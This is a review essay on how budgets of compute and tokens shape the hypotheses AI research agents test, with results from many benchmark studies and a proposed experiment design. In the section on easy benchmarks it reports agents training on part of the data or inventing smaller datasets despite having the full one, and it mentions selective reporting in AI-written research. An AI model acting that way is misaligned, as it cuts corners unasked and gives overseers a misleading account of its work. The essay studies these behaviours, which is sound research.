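The number of attempts is a poor substitute for such a measure. On FIRE-Bench, PrimeScientist ran every plan twice and kept the higher score, so its 13 attempts per question covered only about seven different plans. The simple loop made 27 attempts, but many may have been small variations on a single idea. The scoring also favours familiar answers, because it gives no credit for a correct discovery that isn't among the published findings.

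PrimeScientist's tree contains both the plans it tested and those it never ran, so someone could use it to measure coverage. In one search, the agent investigated why separately trained neural networks learn to recognise the same images first. It tested explanations based on label errors and on network design, and its score rose from 0.689 to 0.857. It also wrote a plan to compare training algorithms and batch sizes but never ran that experiment.

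## How agents respond to the budget they are given

A formula makes PrimeScientist narrow its search as its tokens run out. Most research agents have no such formula. A person sets a limit, and a language model determines how the agent works within it. The limit can stop the agent before it has finished. It can also change what the agent tries, but only if the agent has information about the limit and takes it into account. If the limit has neither effect, raising it changes nothing, and it can't explain what the agent missed.

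### Limits the agent never reaches

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) limited how often an agent could search the web and open pages. Its agents answer hard factual questions and don't run experiments, but the study varied both the limit and whether the agent could see it, which helps separate the effect of the limit from the effect of seeing it. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online.

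| Limit on each tool | Agent sees its budget | Correct answers | Searches used, on average | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

An agent that could see its budget did as well with a limit of 10 searches as one that couldn't did with a limit of 100. It used 40% fewer searches and cost 31% less. These savings were much smaller than the tenfold difference in limits because the agent with a limit of 100 used only about 14 searches. With a limit of 50, the agent used all its searches on fewer than 1% of questions, so raising the limit further had almost no effect. It usually stopped because it thought it had found the answer or was stuck.

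The agent that could see its budget had a tracker that reported, after each tool call, how many calls it had used and how many remained. Accuracy was higher with the tracker for all three models on all three sets of questions, though some of the differences were small. The tracker also included a short guide on how to use the tools at different budget levels, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the call counts from the effect of the advice. An agent that searched more selectively on a small budget may only have been following the guide.

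The tracker helped most when the limit often cut the agent's work short. On 500 software repair tasks with a limit of 50 calls, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8% without the tracker and 55.4% with it, using about 46 calls in both cases. Raising the limit to 60 without the tracker had almost the same effect (53.2%). This is probably because agents that can't see the limit are often still working when their calls run out, while agents that can see it submit a solution in time. If so, the tracker mainly changed when the agent finished, and may have had little effect on which solutions it considered.

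Liu and colleagues also built a system that has to use any budget it has left. After it finds an answer that passes its own checks, it starts again with the remaining calls, and a judge picks the best answer at the end. This raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 18.7% to 24.6%, so the calls that an agent would normally leave unused had some value. But the full system cost about $1.10 per question, 11 times as much as the ordinary agent with the same limit.

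### Exhaustive and selective search in a laboratory

A limit can also change the order in which an agent works. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 5, that chooses which chemical samples to measure. Chemists had tried to make a dye with six oxidants, each in four amounts, and had added four controls. The agent had to find which of the 28 samples contained the most dye. Each measurement required one injection into an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals.

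The researchers had already measured the whole plate, so they could replay the search with different limits. A simulator returned the real measurement for each sample the agent chose. The researchers ran 23 searches.

| Injections allowed | Searches | Found the best sample | Chance for a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 6 | 0 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 43% |
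| 16 to 28 | 8 | 8 | 57% to 100% |

When the agent had 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the samples in order and reached the best one at its 21st injection. With a tighter limit, it started with the samples it expected to be informative and typically reached the best one at about its seventh.

The agent seems to have adapted sensibly to its budget. If it is going to measure every sample, the order would matter only if someone might stop the search early or if each result could help in planning new samples. But the evidence for the change in strategy is a single search, because the researchers ran the 28-injection version only once to save money. They also tested only one plate and one model.

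The budget affected what the agent learned beyond which sample was best. After finding that sample, it used the remaining injections to test different amounts of the same oxidant and to try the other five. Every search with at least 12 injections recovered the correct ranking of all six oxidants. Someone who set the limit at eight would get the best sample but might not learn how the other oxidants compared.

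### Money left over at the end

Research agents can also leave much of a large budget unspent. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in the data given to a model for tables. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and further credits for GPUs. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

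The agent spent just over a third of its budget for model calls on the first question and about 40% on the second. It could check its spending at any time, and its instructions encouraged it to use the rest. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the small or hand-picked data and the weak reasoning from a few failed tests.

The agent came much closer to running out of time than money. On the second question, it finished 3.5 hours before its original 120-hour deadline, received an extra day, and submitted with two hours left. But it made its main choices early. On the persona question, it planned 42 hours of exploration across three methods. It got some positive results from a quick test of the first method, dropped the other two, and ended the exploration after five hours. On both questions, it gave up its most ambitious goals within the first ten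 hours and never fundamentally changed its approach in the remaining 110 or more.

The agent spent much of the remaining time on revision. Its own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. The ideas it dropped in the first few hours were within its budget. With a larger budget, it would probably have revised the same papers more, unless the larger budget also changed how it decided to give up on an idea.

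These are only two questions, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem isn't specific to one model.

Agents in *RSIGym* can also track their spending, because each service call reports its cost and they can check their balance at any time. When the budget rose from $500 to $1,000, results improved in three of the four combinations of agent and benchmark tested. If each result were equally likely to rise or fall regardless of budget, at least three of the four would still improve 31% of the time. This is therefore weak evidence that a larger budget helps, as are the flat scores of the best agents across DrugTargetWorld's three budgets.

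### Runs that spend more and score higher

The largest set of repeated runs comes from *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026). Coding agents were given a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and were asked to improve it. Each run allowed 40 experiments of up to 120 seconds and a total of 18,000 processor-seconds. The main study ran each of the six pairings of three agents and two language models 52 times, for 312 runs.

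In the 302 runs that followed the task's rules on using data, the agents all had the same budget but used very different shares of it.

| Share of processor time used | Runs |
|---|---|
| Up to a quarter | 93 |
| A quarter to a half | 99 |
| A half to three quarters | 40 |
| More than three quarters | 70 |

Runs that used more processor time tended to score higher. Within pairings of agent and model, the rank correlation was +0.55 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.63), and it was positive in all six pairings. Because each comparison is between runs of the same agent and model, the correlation can't come from stronger agents using more processor time.

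Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that 95 runs used less than a quarter of the processor time but still ran all 40 experiments, so their low use wasn't the result of stopping early. They don't specify which study those runs came from. The number fits the main study alone if two rule-breaking runs are added to the 93 such runs that followed the data rules.

The limit on the number of experiments constrained those 95 runs. They averaged less than 113 processor-seconds per experiment, although the total budget would have covered 450. The agents could have used four times as much processor time on each experiment without running fewer experiments. They chose methods that needed less, so a larger processor budget would probably have made no difference.

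Heavier computation was associated with higher scores, but the number of models trained was barely correlated with them (+0.09).

This doesn't prove that using more computation causes better results. An agent that finds a promising method early may go on to run larger versions of it, so early success could lead to more computation. A good initial idea might also happen to need more computation. The study didn't assign different amounts of computation to the runs, so it can't separate these explanations from a real benefit of computation. An experiment could do so by randomly choosing some agents, telling them to use methods that need more computation, and comparing their scores with the rest.

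Among runs that used more than three quarters of the budget, the correlation was only +0.12, and the interval included zero. This might mean that extra computation stops helping, but correlations also tend to shrink when all the runs compared used similar amounts of computation.

The programs kept only a third of their improvement when tested on flights from the following year. Within a pairing, scores for the two years had a rank correlation of only +0.38, so even if heavier computation raised scores on the first year's flights, it might have improved accuracy on later flights by less.

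### Estimating how much a task will cost

To plan around a budget, an agent has to predict what its next steps will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by recording models as they worked on tasks without any limit, then replaying each run up to a given step and asking the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, web searches, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse, so none was research.

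All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, on all four kinds of task. Their predicted ranges were also unreliable. On software repairs, the range contained the true cost between 7% and 44% of the time, depending on the model. The models that completed the most tasks weren't always the best at predicting costs.

If research agents share this optimism, they will start some experiments that they can't finish. Suppose an agent has 20 GPU-hours left and considers an experiment that needs 24. If it predicts 15, it starts the experiment and may use all 20 hours without getting an answer. An agent with accurate predictions would skip the experiment or run a smaller version. Of the five chances in the first section, underestimating the cost raises an expensive hypothesis's chance of being selected but lowers its chance of being recognised.

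The models were also slow to predict failure. On tasks they eventually failed, they usually still predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and predicted failure only in the last fifth. Even so, stopping whenever the model labelled a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs. The success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

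Suppose an agent normally succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and every task uses the same number of tokens. Stopping early would reduce the tokens per success by about 5% even with the smallest saving and the largest loss of successes, and by 24% with the largest saving and the smallest loss. But the same rule in a research agent could remove slow starters, as early stopping can in AutoML.

Training can improve some of these predictions more than others. After Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy at judging whether a task was still possible rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its predicted ranges for resource use remained poor and contained the true value at most 47% of the time.

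### Planning experiments that take half a year

An agent that can run another experiment in five minutes can recover from a bad plan. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) examines what happens when experiments are slow. Each agent runs a simulated greenhouse with four compartments for one year. A crop takes 180 days, and the agent can't change growing conditions, such as temperature and hours of light, once it has planted. Stopping early destroys the crop. At the end, the agent recommends one set of conditions and is scored on the profit per square metre they produce in weather it hasn't seen.

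The rules allow 16 experiments, but the agent can grow at most eight full crops in the year, two in each compartment. Time and space therefore set the actual limit, and an agent that planned all 16 experiments would plan twice as many as it could complete.

Three low-cost language models each ran the greenhouse on 48 simulated sites. Ding and Feng compared them with a version of Bayesian optimisation that started from a grower's standard settings.

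| Method | Profit before experiments (€ per m²) | Profit after one year (€ per m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |

In 94 to 100% of runs, the language models planted one batch and waited for the harvest before planting another. They could read measurements of the growing crops, but they already had the final results by the time they planted again, so the measurements never changed what they planted.

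It isn't clear that this was a mistake. An agent that leaves two compartments empty until mid-season can use early readings to decide what to plant in them, but those crops finish too late for a second planting, so it can grow only six crops instead of eight. The Bayesian method did hold back two compartments, and it gained nothing from the mid-season readings. It scored slightly higher without those readings, 34.34, although that difference could be chance.

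The gap in the table comes partly from information that the language models didn't have. The Bayesian method was given the standard settings, and Ding and Feng had fitted its statistical model to earlier simulations. In a pilot, a plain version without these advantages did €7.30 worse than using the standard settings with no experiments. When experiments are this scarce, where the search starts can matter more than how well the agent uses its budget. However, the Bayesian method also improved more during the year, by €4.28 compared with €1.27 to €2.65 for the language models. The study didn't vary the length of the year or the number of compartments, so its results don't show how the models would respond to a tighter budget.

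### Getting more from the same compute

Stronger models can use a fixed budget very well. In *TasteVal*, the agent being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, runs the experiments. For comparison, *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt on each of eight machine learning tasks. In total, 24 human experts did the same job as the agents, with at least two on each task.

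Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as these best attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The researchers calculate this by comparing two runs and measuring how soon the higher-scoring run reached the other's final score. If an expert finishes a 40-hour budget with a certain score, a model 2.3 times as efficient reaches that score in about 17 GPU-hours. This doesn't mean the model's final score is 2.3 times as good. The interval is wide mainly because results differed greatly between tasks.

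The budget counts GPU-hours but not the agent's tokens, so the agent can think longer in order to run fewer experiments. The researchers tested this with an older model, Opus 5.0, by making it keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. The model began to write down predicted results and conditions for stopping an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the improvement could be due to chance. The total cost rose by 53%, so the extra thinking may suit a user who is short of GPUs rather than money.

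Newer models also make better use of the end of a budget. After 30 of the 40 GPU-hours, GPT-5 still improved its chosen solution in only 21% of runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. But the best human experts were better at telling real improvements from noise. They measured the variation between repeated runs in their first experiment and later ignored any gain smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

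The models were highly efficient, but their ideas were not very original. The researchers classified 540 of the models' submitted solutions and found none with a major component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions had none either. Every run had the same budget of 40 GPU-hours, so these results can't show whether the models or the experts would have tried something more original with a larger one.

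## Separating the effect of budgets from other causes of narrow research

A tight budget could explain why no solution in *TasteVal* was very original, but there are other possible causes. A language model may keep returning to certain kinds of idea. It may have read too few papers, or papers that are too alike. Its objective may reward small improvements to existing methods, and it may lack the tools or benchmarks to test anything else.

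### What happens if only the budget rises

Each explanation leads to a different prediction about an agent that gets a larger budget while everything else stays the same.

| Cause of narrow research | With a larger budget, the agent would test | What would widen the research |
|---|---|---|
| The model's habits | More variants of the same kinds of idea | A different model, prompt or search method |
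| The literature it read | More ideas close to the same papers | More papers, or more varied ones |
| The objective | More ideas that score well on the same measure | A different reward |
| Tools and benchmarks | More ideas that suit the same tools | New tools or benchmarks |
| The budget | Kinds of idea that used to cost too much | A larger budget |

A larger budget can also widen a search simply by allowing more experiments, regardless of how much compute or how many tokens each one uses. If every experiment has a 1% chance of testing some class of hypothesis, 20 experiments have an 18% chance of reaching that class and 200 have an 87% chance. If the budget had biased which hypotheses the agent selected, classes that take more compute or tokens to test would gain more from the increase than classes that take less.

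A small budget may also be one cause of narrow research even if a larger budget changes little, because another cause can still limit the agent. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of proposing a good idea, the agent has a 5% chance of having enough budget to test it, and the other steps always succeed. The agent then finds the idea 0.1% of the time. A budget that always covers the test would alone raise this to 2%, and a prompt that makes the model propose the idea half the time would alone raise it to 2.5%. Making both changes would raise it to 50%.

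### Ideas that are narrow before any experiment

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) examined ideas that agents wrote but never tested. Tang and Yang grouped papers from three major machine learning conferences into 19 research areas based on shared references. In each run, an agent read the titles and abstracts of five related papers from one area and proposed a new idea.

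The study used four agent frameworks. The simplest makes a single request to the model. The AI Scientist revises its idea over five rounds, ResearchAgent plans the problem, method and experiments in separate stages, and Agent Laboratory has a "postdoc" and a "PhD student" discuss a plan. In the paper's May 2026 version, 51,360 runs with six open models of 0.8 to 35 billion parameters produced 37,802 usable ideas.

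To compare ideas, Tang and Yang turned each text into a vector that represents its meaning. Two texts with nearly the same meaning have a cosine similarity close to 1.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to other work in the same area | 0.82–0.84 | 0.77 |
| Similarity to the five starting papers | 0.92 | 0.88, for later papers that cite at least two of them |
| Average citations | 50.4, for the human papers closest to the ideas | 54.9, for papers from the same area and year |
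| Research question already in the starting papers | 85.1% | – |
| Methods already in the starting papers | 62.6% | – |

They conclude that AI ideas are more alike than human papers, stay closer to the work they start from, resemble less influential papers, and differ from earlier work mainly by recombining methods. The first two findings have the most direct support. The third rests on a citation gap of only about 8%, measured on the papers the ideas resemble and not on the ideas themselves. The last measure can't separate recombination from invention, because a method missing from five abstracts could be new or could already exist elsewhere.

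None of these agents ran an experiment, so competition for an experiment budget can't be why some ideas are missing. Of the five chances described in the first section, the narrowing affects the chance that an agent proposes an idea at all.

The model's habits are harder to separate from the effect of the literature. Ideas from different models were almost as similar as ideas from the same model, which could be because the models share habits or because they started from the same papers. Tang and Yang drew 2,140 sets of five from 1,035 papers, so each paper appeared in about ten sets on average. Even a model without habits would write similar ideas if it kept reading the same abstracts. The comparison papers presumably drew on much wider reading.

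A later version of the study covers 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, from physics to sociology, and includes GPT-5.4 on a subset. It compares only the research questions and methods extracted from each text, which reduces the influence of writing style. In all 12 fields, AI ideas were closer to their starting papers than human work was, and they were less varied in every field except mathematics.

### Could token limits have narrowed the ideas?

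Writing ideas uses tokens, so a budget could still have contributed to the narrowness. Tang and Yang gave the agents only five papers because most of the frameworks could fit only a limited amount of text into the model's context window. The frameworks also had a fixed number of rounds to improve an idea.

If too few rounds caused the narrowness, frameworks that make more model calls should produce more varied ideas. The later version measured how far ideas lie from the centre of their research area. It also included Co-Scientist, in which several agents propose, criticise and rank competing hypotheses.

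| Source of ideas | Average distance from the centre |
|---|---|
| Single request | 0.319 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.319 |
| The AI Scientist | 0.320 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.334 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.338 |
| Human papers | 0.362 |

Co-Scientist closed 35% of the gap between a single request and human papers, and ResearchAgent closed 44%. The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory also make several calls but closed almost none of it, so extra calls don't widen ideas by themselves, though some ways of using them might. All five frameworks started from the same five papers, so the comparison can't show whether more reading would help. Giving the same agent five, 20 or 50 papers in separate runs could test this. More text isn't always better, since the earlier study of blind variation found that less detail about a task made ideas more unusual.

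A tight token limit could also make an agent repeat itself by restricting how many of its earlier ideas it can see. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that product ideas from GPT-4o were much less diverse when each came from a separate session. A model that can't see its earlier ideas can't avoid repeating them, but keeping those ideas in the prompt uses tokens.

Some of the prompts also mention cost. The AI Scientist's prompt rules out ideas that an academic laboratory couldn't afford, and Agent Laboratory's prompt calls for a very simple experiment. The single-request prompt specifies a feasible idea without mentioning money, and it led to equally narrow ideas, so the wording about cost probably isn't the main cause. That wording could still have pushed the ideas towards cheaper experiments, but a measure of variety wouldn't detect the change, because a set of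 cheap ideas can be as varied as a set of expensive ones.

### Why agents chose easy benchmarks

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found that The AI Scientist v2 preferred easy benchmarks, and they traced this preference to a cause other than saving compute. Such a preference can look like an attempt to save compute because easy problems often need smaller models and shorter runs.

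Researchers invented a task in which a program learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. They built 20 benchmarks of increasing difficulty, each with the same number of examples, and gave them random names so that an agent couldn't tell from the names which were easy. The AI Scientist v2 had to choose four benchmarks for each research idea it wrote. It wrote 1,000 ideas after seeing the best earlier score on each benchmark, and another 1,000 without seeing any scores. Only 350 ideas in the first group and 308 in the second named the benchmarks chosen.

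| Difficulty of the chosen benchmarks | With earlier scores | Without earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

Without the scores, the choices split almost evenly, and the remaining differences could be due to chance. The experiment budget was the same in both groups, and the system didn't run any of the ideas. Showing it the scores was therefore enough to produce the preference.

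The comparison doesn't show why the scores had this effect. The agent may have preferred benchmarks where a high result seemed likely, or it may have taken a high score as a sign that the test would be quick. In either case, it couldn't have identified the easy benchmarks without scores. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary how long each benchmark takes to run independently of its score.

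Agent Laboratory had a different bias. It chose the first four benchmarks on the list in 82% of the runs that made a choice, and in 80% when it saw no scores. Luo and colleagues shuffled the list each time, so the bias didn't favour any level of difficulty. On a fixed list, it would limit most runs to the same four benchmarks, whatever the budget.

Other behaviour in the study looks more like an attempt to save time or compute. In a separate test, both systems sometimes trained on part of the data or invented a smaller dataset, even though they had the full dataset. In one case, Agent Laboratory logged faster training or prototyping as its reason. Luo and colleagues didn't vary the compute limit, so we can't tell whether a larger budget would have prevented this.

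### Changing the objective at a fixed budget

In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) kept the budget fixed and changed what the agent was looking for. Their system receives a dataset without a research question. It proposes hypotheses, tests them by analysing the data, and uses tree search to decide which results to follow up. The reward is surprise, measured as a change in a language model's belief.

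The system asks the model n times whether a hypothesis is true, then asks another n times after showing it the result. If the model answers yes k₁ times before and k₂ times after, the estimated probability that the hypothesis is true moves from

(1 + k₁) / (2 + n) to (1 + k₁ + k₂) / (2 + 2n)

For example, if eight of the model's ten answers are yes before the test and one of ten is yes afterwards, the estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.45. The result counts as a surprise because the estimate crossed 0.5.

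The researchers replaced this reward with three others, based on the model's direct answer to whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. They kept the search method and the limit of 500 hypotheses per dataset the same. People with scientific training then rated 1,620 of the resulting hypotheses from four datasets.

| Reward | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
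|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Changing the agent's objective, without increasing its budget, strongly affected how often its results surprised people. It had almost no effect on how interesting or useful people found them, so an agent can find more surprising results without finding more valuable ones. The study didn't measure how many topics the agent covered under each objective.

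A larger budget might also have helped. Across all 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found surprises almost as quickly near the end of its 500 tests as at the start. The other search methods slowed down more, and AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more surprises than they did with the same reward and budget.

### More compute for the same search

Other agents seem to run out of new directions before they run out of compute. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, performance typically levelled off after about nine hours. After that, the agents used a disproportionate share of their compute on retries, debugging and repeating similar experiments. This fits better with habits narrowing the agents' research than with budgets doing so.

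In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming task. The runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps persisted after much more compute. To see what each run had explored, the researchers asked a language model which programs took similar approaches and built a map from its answers. Most runs stayed in one region of the map, which the researchers call an idea basin.

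One remedy starts four copies of the agent at three points in the search and continues each time from the copy with the best score. After the first round, the new copies inherit the files but not the chat history. Across 13 tasks with the same total budget, this method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs. On the 11 tasks used to test the parts separately, clearing the history without making copies raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55. The agent's earlier reasoning therefore seems to lower its scores, and a larger budget wouldn't remove that reasoning.

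Agents also differ in how widely they search. *FML-bench* (2025) measured how varied agents' solutions were on machine learning tasks. The AI Scientist scored 24.66, AIDE 23.50 and Claude Code, a general coding agent, 8.75. The choice of model matters too. The AI Scientist's solutions were more varied than AIDE's with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but about equally varied with GPT-5.

Searching more widely doesn't always improve results. The first version of FML-bench linked variety to better results, but the larger *FML-bench* (2026), with six agents and 18 tasks, found no significant link between final performance and either variety or compute. Greedy search tended to work better where improvements were plentiful, and broader search where they were rare.

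### The hardware lottery and the case for cheap agents

People's research also depends on the resources they have. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. It gives examples from early computer science of good ideas that looked like failures because they were poorly matched to the machines of the time. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) predicts, without measuring the effect, that chips designed for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion models, even if those would be better in the long run.

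Comparing agents' ideas with human papers is a poor way to detect what a budget excludes. If people and agents both avoid certain resource-intensive ideas, the comparison won't reveal the omission. Tang and Yang found that agents proposed a narrower range of ideas than people published, but their results can't show what both groups left out.

A cheap agent can test ideas that people couldn't afford to test. AutoDiscovery's limit allows 10,500 hypotheses across 21 datasets, which would take human analysts a very long time. Suppose a success is worth $1,000, and testing an idea on existing data costs $100 if a person does it and $0.20 if an agent does. The person should test only ideas with more than a 10% chance of success, while the agent can test anything above 0.02%, including many unusual ideas that wouldn't be worth the person's time.

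The benefit is much smaller when most of the cost is compute. If the test also needs $500 of GPU time, the minimum chance of success falls only from 60% to 50%. A cheap agent can therefore widen the range of research overall while shifting it towards ideas that need little compute.

### An experiment that would isolate the budget

To isolate the budget's effect, researchers would randomly assign different budgets to the same agent and keep its model, prompt, papers, objective and tools fixed. They would also need a setting in which they already know the good hypotheses, some of which take little compute or few tokens to test and others much more. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the agent had missed anything worthwhile.

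Hypotheses that take a lot of compute or tokens to test are often unfamiliar or complicated as well, and an agent might avoid them for those reasons. In a simulation, researchers can vary how much of the budget it takes to test two classes of hypotheses. Testing class A would use less of the budget than testing class B in half the runs, and more in the other half. The researchers would then record how often the agent tests each class.

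| Class and price | Tested with a small budget | Tested with a large budget |
|---|---|---|
| A, cheap | 80% | 95% |
| A, expensive | 15% | 75% |
| B, cheap | 10% | 20% |
| B, expensive | 2% | 15% |

Price and budget explain most of the neglect of class A. The agent mostly ignores class B even when it is cheap and the budget is large, so something else must be the main cause. Logs of the proposals would show whether the model failed to generate class B ideas or generated them and rejected them.

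It can still be sensible for an agent to skip a class of tests that uses a lot of compute or tokens. Researchers would therefore have to work out which tests were worth the compute or tokens they required, given what the agent could have known at the time, and compare those with the tests it ran. They must also vary a limit that the agent reaches. Many runs in the flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not reach the processor limit.

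The experiment would need about 80 runs at each budget to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in how often the agent tests a class.

No published study appears to meet all these conditions. The drug-discovery simulation by Margolis and colleagues comes closest, but they ran each model only once per population and budget.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of a larger budget. Its agents buy simulated data to find out which variables directly affect an outcome, and the researchers raised the agents' budget 125-fold. The researchers know the answers and can trace each error to a gap in the evidence.

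| | Smallest budget | 125 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Found exactly the right causes | 17% | 78% |
| Errors on variables the agent never tested | 90% | 0% |
| Errors on variables tested without holding others fixed | 6% | 81% |
| Attempts with at least one controlled experiment | 0% | 15% |

With the larger budget, the agent no longer left any variables untested. But it still rarely ran controlled experiments, which change one variable and hold the others fixed. Without that control, a variable that acts only through another can look like a direct cause.

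The budget can't explain this second gap, because experiments are charged by the number of samples, and holding other variables fixed reduces the number needed. Limiting how many samples the agent could buy at once raised the share of attempts with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%, and the share of correct answers from 21% to 64%. In another test, written instructions led three models that had run no controlled experiments to run between 2.7 and 4.5 per attempt. With four basic statistical tools and the original budget, the agent did better than it had with 125 times the budget and no tools.

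This is direct evidence that a small budget can leave hypotheses untested, and that the agent's habits can cause a different gap in the same search. But Liu and colleagues didn't make some variables use more of the budget to test than others, so the study can't show whether a tight budget steers an agent away from hypotheses that would use more of it.

The full experiment could be run in two other environments. *RSIGym* lets researchers change the total budget while everything else stays the same, but nobody knows in advance which ideas will work there. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) uses laboratory problems whose good answers are known. In one materials problem, 20 of 604 candidate designs qualify and the agent can test 64, so testing at random would find about two. Researchers could sort the qualifying designs into classes, make tests of each class use a different amount of the budget,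 and vary the total budget.

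## Testing what a budget caused an agent to miss

People who run or review an ordinary agent can't do that controlled experiment, because they don't know in advance which hypotheses are good. But they can record what the agent rejects, test some of it, and repeat the search at other budgets.

### Recording every rejection

A useful record has an entry for every proposal, including those the agent never tested. Each entry gives the proposal's estimated compute and token use, how long its benefit should take to appear, the stage at which the agent rejected it, the reason, and how much budget was left. The agent should estimate compute and token use before it filters any proposals, or those it rejects first will have no estimate.

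*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura et al., 2026) describes agents that study quantum spins in diamond. One agent, acting as principal investigator, rejected 75 proposals in about 30 hours because they were logically invalid, already known, insignificant or impossible to test. The researchers counted both the decisive reason for each rejection and every other reason the agent gave. Counting the other reasons matters when studying budgets, because an agent may reject a proposal mainly as unoriginal when it would also have exceeded the budget.

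The rejections also changed the search. A manager agent found that a few recurring ideas accounted for 52 of 56 new proposals and excluded those ideas from then on. The next nine proposals covered seven new directions. The investigator also chose one rejected proposal as a promising starting point, and a revised version became the project's research question, so an agent can reject the first version of a good idea.

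Records also help outside reviewers. Luo and colleagues used a language model to detect flaws in AI-written research, such as selective reporting. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper and 74% when it also saw the logs and code.

### A public register of hypotheses

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose a central register where AI agents would enter each hypothesis they generate before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. The agent's software could make the entries automatically, so leaving a hypothesis out would be deliberate. The register is meant to discourage selective reporting and to preserve failures that journals rarely publish.

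The register wouldn't necessarily show what a budget excluded. Because the duty to register applies before a test, an agent that rejects 900 proposals and tests 100 might register only the 100. The register would also have to include rejected proposals, with their costs and the reasons for rejection. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that compliance would be difficult and that companies may not share their hypotheses. If the companies with the largest budgets stayed out, the register would probably contain too few hypotheses that are expensive to test.

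Experience in medicine suggests further limits to preregistration. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 362 clinical trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals. Researchers had registered 312 of them, and over a quarter of the trials had discrepancies in their main outcomes. In anaesthesia, *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* found major discrepancies in almost half of the preregistered studies. Automatic registration would prevent late entries, but someone would still have to compare each entry with the published result.

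### Testing a random sample of rejected proposals

Suppose an agent tests 100 of 1,000 proposals and rejects the other 900. A reviewer picks 45 of the rejected proposals at random and runs them in full. Two of them beat the median result of the accepted proposals. The estimated number of such proposals among all 900 is

900 × 2/45 = 40

This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two successes. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.5% to 15.2%, or about 5 to 136 of the 900 proposals. Of the accepted proposals, 50 beat the median by definition, so the estimated retention rate is 50/(50 + 40) = 56%, but it could be from 27% to 91%. If none of the 45 had succeeded, there could still be up to 71 good proposals among the 900. Testing 180 and finding eight good ones would give the same estimate of 40, with a narrower interval of about 17 to 77.

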